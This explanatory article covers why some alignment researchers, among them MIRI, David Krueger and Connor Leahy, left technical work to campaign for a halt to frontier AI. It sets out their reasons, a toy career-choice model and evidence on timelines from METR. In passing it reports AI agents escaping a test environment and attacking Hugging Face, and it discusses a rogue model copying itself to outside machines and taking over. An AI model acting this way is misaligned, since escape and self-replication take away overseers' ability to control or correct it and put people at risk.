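# Why some AI safety researchers leave technical alignment work to call for a halt

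## People who left alignment work to call for a halt

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Technical alignment work is research on methods for doing this. Some researchers train models on people's judgments of the models' answers. Others try to work out what happens inside a trained network, or study the mathematics of agents that pursue goals. Policy work, advocacy and the testing of finished models are separate activities, although people move between them. People in all these areas worry about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and about a possible successor, superintelligence, which would outdo humans in nearly every field.

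Since about 2022, a few alignment researchers have decided that the research will not succeed in time, and now argue publicly that governments should stop the development of more capable AI. The best-documented cases are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that was among the first to work on alignment; David Krueger, a former Cambridge professor; and Connor Leahy, who co-founded an alignment start-up in London.

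A halt here means an enforced stop to building more capable frontier AI, with no fixed end date. A pause is a stop with a planned end, and a slowdown only reduces the speed of development. In March 2023, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. MIRI wants a halt, through an international agreement to stop progress toward smarter-than-human AI until human understanding has changed drastically and malicious or careless people cannot get hold of such systems. It does not want the halt to last forever, and its leaders have written that they would think it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence.

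The proposals also differ in what they would forbid. ControlAI, a campaign group, calls on its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, for "prohibiting the development of superintelligent AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called in *TIME* in 2023 for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs. Mattila, a sceptic of doomsday scenarios, reports in the interview *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger wants "enforceable, international limits on AI capabilities" and thinks the most robust method would be to stop making advanced AI chips. These differences matter for enforcement, because inspectors can count chips or estimate the computing power behind a training run, whereas a ban on superintelligence requires someone to judge, before a system exists, whether it would be superintelligent.

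### Leaving a company, leaving research, calling for a halt

News stories about safety researchers who quit often conflate three acts: leaving a company, leaving technical work, and calling for a halt. A person can do any one of them without the others. Raj (2026), in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, reported two examples from one week in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI developer Anthropic, saying that it and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". He is a borderline case because he had trained models and had not worked on alignment. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, warned of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" but joined OpenAI's nonprofit board, believing the company could reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion.

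None of the three main cases involves a departure from a frontier AI company. Krueger left a government institute. Leahy signed the call for a pause while running his own start-up, which he closed three years later. MIRI changed its priorities but kept some of its research going, so nobody there needed to leave.

Few first-person accounts cover the whole change from alignment research to campaigning for a halt. MIRI has published a detailed one, Krueger has written a three-part series of blog posts, and Leahy announced his move in March 2026 in a retrospective on his company. These accounts show what reasons people give for the change, but they are too few to show how common it is among alignment researchers. Campaigners also write to persuade, so the reason they put first may not be the one that changed their minds.

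### MIRI

MIRI has changed course several times. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. He dropped that assumption once he looked into the problem, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, then called "Friendly AI". From roughly 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities interested in existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. In 2013 it took up what it called Agent Foundations, research into the basic theory of reasoning and decision-making that a reliable artificial agent would need. From 2017 to 2020 it focused mainly on a second set of alignment projects that involved much more engineering.

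In December 2020, Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, wrote that the second push had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep the institute's main efforts there. MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans. Late in 2021, Yudkowsky described the situation as incredibly grim and wrote, "I don't actually see a way out through hard work alone."

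Yet MIRI did not start campaigning for a halt at that point. Until 2023 it still had much more hope for some technical way out than for an international agreement, which it thought would be obviously difficult. Its disappointment with its own research came about three years before the change of strategy, which also required a change in its beliefs about politics.

MIRI changed direction during 2023, and Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, announced the change in a mission and strategy update in January 2024. Harlan Stewart, who writes the institute's newsletter, later explained that it did so because it had become "increasingly pessimistic that humanity will be able to solve the alignment problem in time", and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to "hit the brakes" on frontier AI for a very long time.

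Bourgon based the first reason partly on the lack of progress, at MIRI and elsewhere, and partly on how fast the companies were moving. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they expected, and made it seem more plausible that a dangerous system would need few further algorithmic advances. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI of roughly human breadth) was nine years. Most respondents said under ten years, though one said 52.

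To support the second reason, he pointed to the public response. Yudkowsky's article was the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and Stewart adds that it led to worried questions at a White House press briefing. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That December, Bourgon was one of sixteen guests at a Senate forum, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking everyone for their probability of an AI catastrophe.

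All of this is evidence of attention, but it does not show that any government is willing to stop anything, and MIRI did not claim otherwise. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts of this kind seemed "very unlikely to save us" and that every other plan known to the institute seemed even less likely to work. MIRI's case for the change is therefore that policy work has a better chance than research, though both chances are poor. Showing that a halt is improbable does not refute this. A critic has to argue that research has the better chance, or that the two efforts help each other. Bourgon also named a lesser goal in case a moratorium proves out of reach. He called it an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if policymakers later decide they must.

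One colleague disagreed, and MIRI printed the dissent with the announcement. The colleague wrote that MIRI had a greater advantage in research over the medium to long term, and that it should turn towards work that regulators can use, such as safety standards and ways to measure compliance. The colleague also expected more from persuading scientific advisers and decision-makers in the AI companies than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. People at MIRI also differed over what a halt would be for. Soares and Yudkowsky hold that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of ability. They would use the time to enhance human intelligence, perhaps by running copies of human minds on computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Bourgon reported that others at MIRI had varying degrees of hope for that plan.

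MIRI hired staff to carry out the new strategy. Stewart describes "broad public communication and policy change" as the new top priority, with a growing communications team under Gretta Duleba, more articles and interviews, and a revived newsletter. MIRI treats communication as a means to the policy goal, and it has made a principle of stating its views candidly even when they sound extreme. It also set up a small technical AI governance group, whose members still do technical work but now focus on regulation. The group started with two people and planned to have five to eight by the end of the year. Part of its job was to study the limits of responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise particular safeguards at particular levels of danger.

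### David Krueger

Krueger worried about AI long before he began his campaign. He subtitled his blog series *Diary of a Doomer* as a record of more than twelve years of arguing about AI risk. In it, he says he got his start in the field through a course on neural networks, which he picked out of curiosity while giving up on becoming a professional musician. The teacher was Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning, but Krueger knew nothing of his reputation. Krueger went on to become a deep learning researcher and a professor known for work on AI safety. He argued about the danger for a decade before campaigning for a halt, so he presumably changed his mind more about the remedy than about the danger.

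Krueger changed his position sometime between 2023 and 2026. He had a part in the extinction statement of May 2023. He then spent six months helping to establish the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute, one of the first government bodies for studying the risks of advanced AI, and left in early 2024. Mattila writes that he has since called many of the methods "silly" and "BS", inadequate to the scale of the problem. He now thinks human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. His new organization, Evitable, aims to "put an end to the reckless race to develop superintelligence". He would make governments mainly responsible for enforcement, above all those of the United States and China.

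The host of the podcast For Humanity introduced an interview with Krueger by summarizing his views, which included two further reasons. In the host's words, research alone will not save us, because AI is also a crisis of governance and public awareness, and there are less than five years left to change course. Krueger's own posts are better evidence for another reason, his distrust of the companies. During an online argument in 2026, after OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment, he asked why anyone would assume that the company would know, and would disclose, if a model had copied itself to outside machines. He put the burden of proof on OpenAI to show with very high confidence that this had not happened. If copies of a rogue system are already loose, he argued, nobody can stop it from improving itself or taking over without tracking down or containing every copy. On that view,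 a halt would need to happen before a rogue system copies itself to outside machines, which could occur without the public knowing.

Krueger works full-time on Evitable, and the subjects of his posts reflect his change of audience. They include a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders, a possible lawsuit over extinction risk, and the political feasibility of stopping AI. He still argues with alignment researchers over technical definitions, such as whether a model that seeks reward has learned the wrong goal or has exploited a badly chosen one. He says he wrote his daily posts in an hour or two each, so they are better read as statements of position than as finished arguments.

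### Connor Leahy

Leahy came to alignment from building language models. In 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a group that set out to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3 and publish the results. Its GPT-J, released in June 2021, was then the largest open model of that type. In March 2022 he founded Conjecture with Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour. In *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, they announced that they aimed to "scale alignment research" with venture capital funding. According to the Alignment Forum's *Conjecture (org)* page, the startup's first research directions were new ways of reasoning about large language models, interpretability at scale, and the history and philosophy of alignment.

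The company later moved to an approach it named cognitive emulation. It would use ordinary code that engineers can follow wherever possible, confine neural networks to bounded parts of the system, and keep the whole system's capabilities below the level at which it could do something nobody had predicted. Leahy said he hoped to make the classic problems of alignment irrelevant more than to solve them, because developers could choose not to build a system if they could not ensure how it would behave.

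The plan's obvious gap is that another developer can choose differently. When a critic objected that engineers often give up understanding for capability, Leahy conceded that nothing in his method would prevent this: "Ultimately, this is a governance problem, not a technical problem." Elsewhere, while he still ran Conjecture, he wrote that everyone dies unless some mechanism stops reckless actors from building doomsday machines. He added, "All the technical alignment research in the world is irrelevant to this point."

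Leahy's argument differs from MIRI's, which depends on speed and would lose most of its force if alignment researchers made a breakthrough next year. Leahy's would still apply, because some people would decline to use a method that works. Its strength depends on the method, though. If alignment turned out to be cheap, most developers would have their own reasons to adopt it, and the problem would shrink to policing a few. A critic at the time also replied that no plan for a pause had seriously addressed how to enforce it on Russia and China, and that Leahy would do more good by making the systems already on their way follow instructions reliably.

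Leahy moved from research to advocacy gradually. He signed the pause letter in March 2023 and the extinction statement in May, and by the British government's AI Safety Summit that November he was working with ControlAI to press governments for a pause on artificial general intelligence. In March 2026 he announced that Conjecture was closing and that he was joining ControlAI, which he had been advising, as its US director. Money may also have been a factor. He had said that he could not afford the computing cluster or the new research team that parts of the agenda needed. He was talking about the agenda, not the closure, but the remark suggests that by 2026 he had less research to give up than his job changes alone imply.

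IBTimes UK's *AI Whistleblower Warns Superintelligence Could Overtake Human Control by 2027* paraphrases an interview in which he gave his more recent reasons. He argued that solving alignment could take mathematicians, engineers, neuroscientists and philosophers decades, while superintelligence could follow quickly once AI systems match the best AI engineers and begin to improve themselves.

### The stated reasons side by side

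The table shows which of the reasons people most often give for this change appear in each of the three cases. A dash means the reason does not appear in the statements above, though the person may well have given it elsewhere.

| Reason | MIRI | Krueger | Leahy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little time is left | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were stronger than some staff expected | Less than five years to change course | Superintelligence could come soon after AI matches top engineers |
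| Alignment is unsolved | The field is very unlikely to progress fast enough | Many current methods are inadequate | A solution could take decades |
| Safety research itself does harm | — | — | Conjecture kept some findings private; he did not give this as a reason for leaving |
| Developers are racing | — | The race is "reckless" | American companies stoked the race, and others then joined |
| Companies' own safeguards deserve little trust | Studies the limits of company policies | OpenAI might not know of, or disclose, an escaped model | Companies try to evade oversight |
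| A halt can be won | Public and officials were more receptive than expected | Governments could enforce limits, the US and China above all | The political problems are "possible and necessary to solve" |

The entry on private findings refers to a policy Conjecture wrote in its first months for withholding results that might help others build more dangerous systems. Conjecture invited other organizations to adopt a similar policy. Several expressed support, but by Conjecture's own account none publicly committed to one.

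On the last row, MIRI and Leahy believe that a halt is possible, but not necessarily likely. MIRI judged it "very unlikely". Leahy called the political problems solvable, but in the same comment he wrote of humanity's prospects, "I do not think we are going to make it".

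## How the reasons combine into a decision, and what kinds of claim they are

A researcher can hold any one of these six reasons and stay in technical work. Someone who expects dangerous AI within five years may decide that alignment research is more urgent than ever. Someone who fears an imminent loss of control may try to reduce the risk from inside a company, as Paul Christiano did when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. The reasons lead to a campaign for a halt only in combination. Reconstructed in full, the argument has six premises:

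1. AI capable of causing a catastrophe is likely to arrive soon.
2. Alignment research will not be ready by then.
3. One more person's technical work would help little, or would do harm.
4. The companies will not stop by themselves.
5. Governments could bring about a halt, and a halt would improve the outcome.
6. This person can help to bring it about, and would do more good that way than through research.

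Therefore this person should leave technical work and campaign for a halt.

Most of the premises rule out an obvious objection to campaigning for a halt. If dangerous AI were fifty years away, researchers might have time to finish the technical work, and the campaign could wait. If the companies were going to stop anyway, a campaign would be unnecessary. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, on leaving Anthropic, complained that the company and OpenAI were more focused on beating each other.

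The case MIRI's supporters make depends heavily on the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time. In the discussion beneath MIRI's 2024 strategy update, one defender of the new strategy wrote that without this premise they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention". Another commenter put the chance of doom from failed alignment at about half, and the chance of doom even after successful alignment at about half too, counting the loss of most of the future's value as doom. That leaves roughly one chance in four of a good outcome, and the commenter thought those odds more than enough to justify something like a pause. So a person can support a pause without claiming that alignment will almost certainly fail, but only by adding another danger to the argument.

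The claim that technical work does harm is a reason to stop doing it, but not by itself a reason to campaign for a halt, since the researcher could simply retire. Researchers can also leave without believing that their work does harm. In the comments on *Should safety researchers quit frontier labs*, a 2026 forum post by the head of a training programme for safety researchers, one participant noted that research might do some good while another job did more. The participant's example was Joe Benton, who left Anthropic for METR, an organization that tests AI models.

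For some people, the political premise came last. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, Elmore writes that she had worried for years that alignment research was too slow or would never work. She did not have "the chops" for the research and saw no other way to help, so she worked in animal welfare. She quit when it began to look as though the public and the government might act on a pause. She never did alignment research, so her case shows only how someone can fear that alignment will go unsolved but not act on that fear until a remedy seems available.

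### A simple model of the choice

A small model shows how the premises interact. It is an illustration, and its numbers are inventions. Suppose someone is choosing between a career in advocacy and a career in technical work, and cares only about the chance that advanced AI turns out well. Let S1 be the chance of a good outcome with a halt and S0 the chance without one. Let h be the amount by which one career in advocacy raises the chance of a halt. Then:

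Value of advocacy = h × (S1 − S0)

Let t be the amount by which one technical career raises the chance of a good outcome, and c the amount by which the same work lowers it, for instance by making AI more capable. Then:

Value of technical work = t − c

If h is 0.000001, t is 0.0000001 and c is zero, then advocacy is worth 0.0000003 when S0 is 0.5 and S1 is 0.8, three times as much as technical work. When S0 is 0.9 and S1 is 0.95, advocacy is worth 0.00000005, half as much as technical work. The person's abilities and the political odds are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the view of AI's prospects.

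A positive c reverses the second result if it exceeds 0.00000005, half of t. At c = 0.00000006, for example, technical work is worth 0.00000004, and advocacy is again worth more. If c exceeds t, the research is worse than doing nothing. *When is AI safety research harmful* describes two ways c could arise. Safety research can make AI systems better at doing what their owners want, and some of it may require advances in the systems' abilities, such as a better model of human psychology. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, where p(doom) is the probability of an AI catastrophe, suggests that individuals consider moving to policy work.

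The table gives these cases and one more, with c and the two values in chances per ten million.

| Case | S0 | S1 | c | Advocacy | Technical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling outlook, halt helps a lot | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Good outlook, halt helps a little | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Good outlook, research does some harm | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Very poor outlook, halt helps a little | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

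The last row matters for the campaigners' argument because someone can think humanity is very likely doomed without a halt and still do better to stay in research, if a halt would barely improve the odds. With these values of h and t, and no harm from research, advocacy is the better choice only if a halt would raise the chance of a good outcome by more than 0.1. Pessimism about alignment leaves room for an increase that large, but doesn't show that a halt would produce it. For someone who puts S0 at 0.9 or higher, such an increase is impossible.

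The ratio of h to t matters just as much, and it varies from person to person. In November 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez announced that they had changed their minds about what technical people should do, and recommended that 40 to 60 percent of alignment researchers work on "buying time", up from the roughly 20 percent they thought were already doing so. They assumed that human-level AI would probably arrive in five to fifteen years and that existing approaches to alignment were unlikely to work.

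Larsen and colleagues based their case largely on differences in talent. They found it plausible that the best alignment researchers are more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. A median researcher who wins a year of delay gives the best researchers another year to work, which may achieve more than a year of the median researcher's own research. By this argument, the median researcher should switch to seeking delay and the best should stay in research, even if they agree about everything else. Larsen and colleagues mostly had in mind measures milder than a halt, such as tests for dangerous behaviour and talks with staff at AI companies. They admitted they had less experience with anything involving governments.

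### What the model leaves out

S1 depends on the kind of halt, so anyone who gives it a value needs to say which halt they mean. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading AI developer and a rival six months behind. Its main case assumes that the dangerous period of rapid AI progress would last 18 months at full speed. In that case, a 24-month pause that both sides obey leaves a 6.7 percent chance of global catastrophe. If only the leader pauses, the chance is 29 percent, even when it picks the best moment. If the dangerous period would last 36 months instead, the chances are 26.1 and 49 percent. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

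The gap between S1 and S0 could be negative. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* argues that if America paused and China did not, China would have caught up by the end of the pause. The companies that care most about safety are also the most likely to obey, so a badly enforced pause would mainly hurt them. If the gap is negative, a campaigner with a large h would do more damage than one with a small h.

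*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models when to start a 12-month pause for safety research, in a scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If everything researchers learn stays useful, it is best to start at once, which cuts the risk by about 60 percentage points. If half of that knowledge goes out of date as AI changes, and safety research becomes three times as productive along the way, it is best to start about nine months later. Waiting then cuts the risk by 47.9 points, slightly more than the 44.8 points from starting at once.

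The model also subtracts harm from the value of research but not from the value of advocacy. Larsen and colleagues note that both careers can do more harm than good. The commenter who gave humanity roughly one chance in four warned MIRI that errors in a large public campaign could discredit everyone who calls for a pause. A fairer version would subtract harm from the value of advocacy too.

The two efforts also depend on each other. A halt meant to give alignment researchers more time would achieve little if they had all left to campaign for it. This objection applies less to Soares and Yudkowsky, who would use the time to enhance human intelligence.

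Finally, some people object to taking part regardless of the calculation. One commenter on *Should safety researchers quit frontier labs* argued that staying means "complicity in existential risk" if a researcher's job becomes producing good scores on alignment tests while ignoring clear signs of misalignment. Someone who agrees might resign even if t were larger than c. The model omits this reason because it includes only effects on the outcome.

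### Four kinds of claim

People who disagree about a halt may be disagreeing about facts, predictions or values, and evidence helps more with some of these than with others. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to extract arguments about AI from Lex Fridman's interview podcast. It paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions and looked for root disagreements, meaning those that did not derive from another disagreement. On existential risk, 40.1 percent of the root disagreements concerned causes, 25.7 percent forecasts, 19.0 percent present facts and only 11.1 percent values. In one pairing, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treated human extinction as unacceptable, but they differed over whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from its failures.

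That is good evidence that the public argument over existential risk is not mainly about values. It is weaker evidence about the choice between research and campaigning, because the people who face that choice mostly already agree that AI is dangerous. Values are also easy to miss in a transcript. Koçak and colleagues found that speakers left 42.5 percent of their evaluative premises unstated, so the language models had to infer them.

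It helps to sort the claims behind a decision to leave research by what could settle them. A claim is checkable if existing or obtainable evidence could show it to be true or false. Part of the premise about harmful research is checkable, because anyone with access to the records can find out whether a company used a particular safety technique to make a product more capable. A predicted date for the arrival of dangerous AI also becomes checkable, but perhaps only after the decision no longer matters.

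A conditional forecast is a prediction of what would happen if some action were or were not taken. MIRI (2024) made one in its end-of-year update, calling a catastrophe on the scale of extinction "extremely likely" unless governments act together to suspend work on frontier AI. This prediction combines the premises about alignment and the companies. Nobody will find out whether it was right if governments suspend the work, and if they don't, each year without a catastrophe will be only weak evidence against it, because it gives no date.

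The sixth premise, that this person would do more good as a campaigner, is a strategic judgment, meaning a choice about what to do when the facts are uncertain. It depends on conditional forecasts, the person's skills and their attitude to risk. Two researchers with the same forecasts may reasonably choose differently, since one may accept a tiny chance of affecting something enormous while the other wants visible results.

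A value judgment is a claim about what is good or right, and facts alone cannot settle it. The premise that a halt would improve the outcome includes one, because people have to decide what counts as an improvement. A pause campaigner commenting on *Should safety researchers quit frontier labs* said a pause is meant to let society work out what future it wants, not just to let technical researchers solve some problems first. Another commenter replied that if AI is aligned well enough for people to survive and keep their power, the upheaval will very likely be good on balance. These two could agree on every technical forecast and still assign different values to S1 − S0.

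Most of the six premises mix several kinds of claim. For example, "The companies will not stop by themselves" rests on a checkable record of what they have done and a forecast of what they would do under pressure they have not yet faced.

### What would have happened otherwise

The effect of an action is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Philosophers and economists call the second part the counterfactual. Every letter in the model except S0 and S1 stands for such a difference, and people can observe only what happened.

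*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a post from 2026, applies this to safety jobs. It argues that AI companies already spend roughly what their commercial interests call for, and that they have wanted more safety work since OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. If a researcher declines work that a company wants anyway, the company or someone else will probably get it done. So t may be close to zero even if the work is excellent. c shrinks too, because most of the harm would also have happened anyway. The post argues that ambitious alignment research and policy advocacy are likely to have more impact, because companies have little commercial reason to supply either.

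Advocacy's counterfactual impact is also uncertain. Another campaigner might have persuaded the same senator, and the post concedes that technology companies would probably respond to more advocacy with more lobbying. It argues that the lobbying would at least cost them money, that the public distrusts them, and that they may not be able to cancel all the gains. These conjectures are plausible, but nobody has measured h.

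Comparisons between companies can sometimes stand in for evidence of what would have happened without safety researchers. In the comments on *Should safety researchers quit frontier labs*, one person claimed that commercial progress would have halted if alignment researchers had refused to fix the surface faults of early GPT-4. A critic replied that the company would have found less responsible people to do it. The first commenter then offered Elon Musk's company xAI as a "decent control group", because it employed few far-sighted alignment researchers and its chatbot had repeatedly embarrassed it, but admitted that Musk's personal interference in training was also a major factor. The critic added that xAI had been neither first to market nor best, which would explain its small number of users regardless of its safety staff. xAI differs from its rivals in too many ways to show what they would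 have been like without their researchers.

No such comparison exists for a worldwide halt, since there is only one world to try it in. In the same discussion, a member of OpenAI's alignment team responded to this kind of uncertainty by urging people to choose jobs with a measurable good effect within the next few years. That rule favours research with visible results over a campaign that may produce nothing for a decade and then succeed all at once. A campaigner who expects catastrophe within that decade would answer that the rule excludes the only kind of work with a large enough effect to matter.

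## Shorter timelines

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. The argument that a short timeline justifies a halt compares the time until dangerous AI arrives with the time alignment research still needs. Suppose dangerous AI is eight years away and alignment researchers need twenty more years at their present rate. One more researcher might save a few days. Doubling the number of researchers might save much less than ten years, because some work can't begin until other work is finished. A halt would lengthen the eight years. So anyone who believes the gap is this large should try to delay dangerous AI, since extra research can't close it.

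MIRI changed strategy because it doubted that alignment research would "have time to bear fruit" unless policy gave the field more time. In its 2023 staff poll, the median timeline was nine years, or 2032, and the mean was 14.6 years, or 2038. Krueger's five-year limit, as For Humanity reported it in early 2026, ends by early 2031.

Some advocates now give much earlier dates. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that he had seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if someone builds it in 2027, and concluded, "We need more time." He also reported that Paul Christiano, who had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit two months earlier, thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months. Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

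### METR's time horizon

Many of these forecasts rely on a measure from METR, which tests AI models. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in programming and research, and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and calls this the model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the test tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

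METR (2026) estimated in January that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes. The estimate was 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. By METR's calculations, the horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. Over a year, those rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17, respectively.

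Some of the apparent speed-up came from a change in the test. METR had just enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228. On the new set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, which made the trend steeper. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

The test also ran short of hard tasks. METR can locate a model's horizon only if the model fails a fair number of them, and just 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) pointed out that when Claude Opus 4.6 scored about twelve hours in early 2026, the confidence interval ran from five hours to 66. METR's tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, called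 readings above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks.

METR published a new version on November 20, 2026, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled their paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which makes it grow about tenfold in a year. A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already spending a sizable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The November figure does not show a slowdown yet.

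A working year is about fifty working weeks, so a model that can do week-long tasks needs between five and six more doublings to do year-long ones. That takes about 20 months at the November rate and about three years at the slow 196-day rate, so the dispute over doubling time moves the date by less than a year and a half. Whether METR's tasks resemble the work that people want AI to do matters more.

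### Checkable tasks and real research

Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, and reinforcement learning improves models most on tasks of this kind. The new version includes some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review.

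*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (iXBT, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published from its own research staff. OpenAI's agents now complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents do well at monitoring training runs (79 percent) and badly at writing code to run and serve models (25 percent). Staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

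These agents succeed half the time on real work that takes roughly two to four hours, compared with about forty hours on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam, a critic of fast forecasts, emphasizes this gap and argues that it is growing and that real work is much messier than benchmarks. By his account, the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the best-known fast forecast implied.

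If real work always lags METR's tasks by a factor of ten, that delays the forecast dates by a little over three doublings, or about a year at the current rate. A widening gap would undermine the forecasts much more. But Naam's evidence for widening covers only a few months, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks are now harder, the success rates understate the progress.

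### How much AI speeds up AI research

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines results from many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index, so the score doesn't depend on any one set of tasks. iXBT gives Epoch's estimate of frontier progress as 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version as 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points.

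The fastest growth on record comes from inside Anthropic. In August 2026 the company said that it did not believe its models had reached the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. METR had doubted an earlier assessment of this kind. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic then gave METR eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff, as Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

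METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz quotes the assessment at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, with little human help.

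METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. It saw no significant bottleneck for the next twelve months but was not confident, having changed its mind several times as more data came in. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the finding. He also notes that Anthropic's public models alone could still support the argument that the pace hasn't changed, apart from one jump, so the case for a steady acceleration depends on models the company hasn't released.

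Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and, to avoid helping rivals, removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. For now, only people with access to Anthropic's records can check the doubling.

Employees' estimates are much higher but much less reliable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic said that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. If the company as a whole moves only twice as fast, either staff overestimate their gains or most of the extra output contributes little to the final model.

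METR also ran a small experiment that points the other way. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a language model in the least time, and METR estimated that each one-percent gain takes them about $2,500 of labour. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve an already fast record. By METR's rough estimate, people would have gained about four percent for that money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1 and 1.5 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. The results are also compatible with a doubling at Anthropic, because METR's agents worked alone, while Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly helps by assisting people.

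A doubled pace now doesn't mean that the pace will keep rising. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. One objection is that automated researchers could run short of computing power for experiments. Davidson thinks the doubling refutes the strictest version of this objection, but that a shortage could still appear later. A shortage would affect how many months or years lie between automated research and superintelligence, which matters to someone deciding whether to call for a halt.

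### Forecasts and revisions

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI overtakes humans in 2027. Not everyone who wrote it expected events to move that fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* answered "Sort of no" to whether they did, and one co-author, Eli Lifland, had a median estimate of 2030 for an AI that could outdo human programmers.

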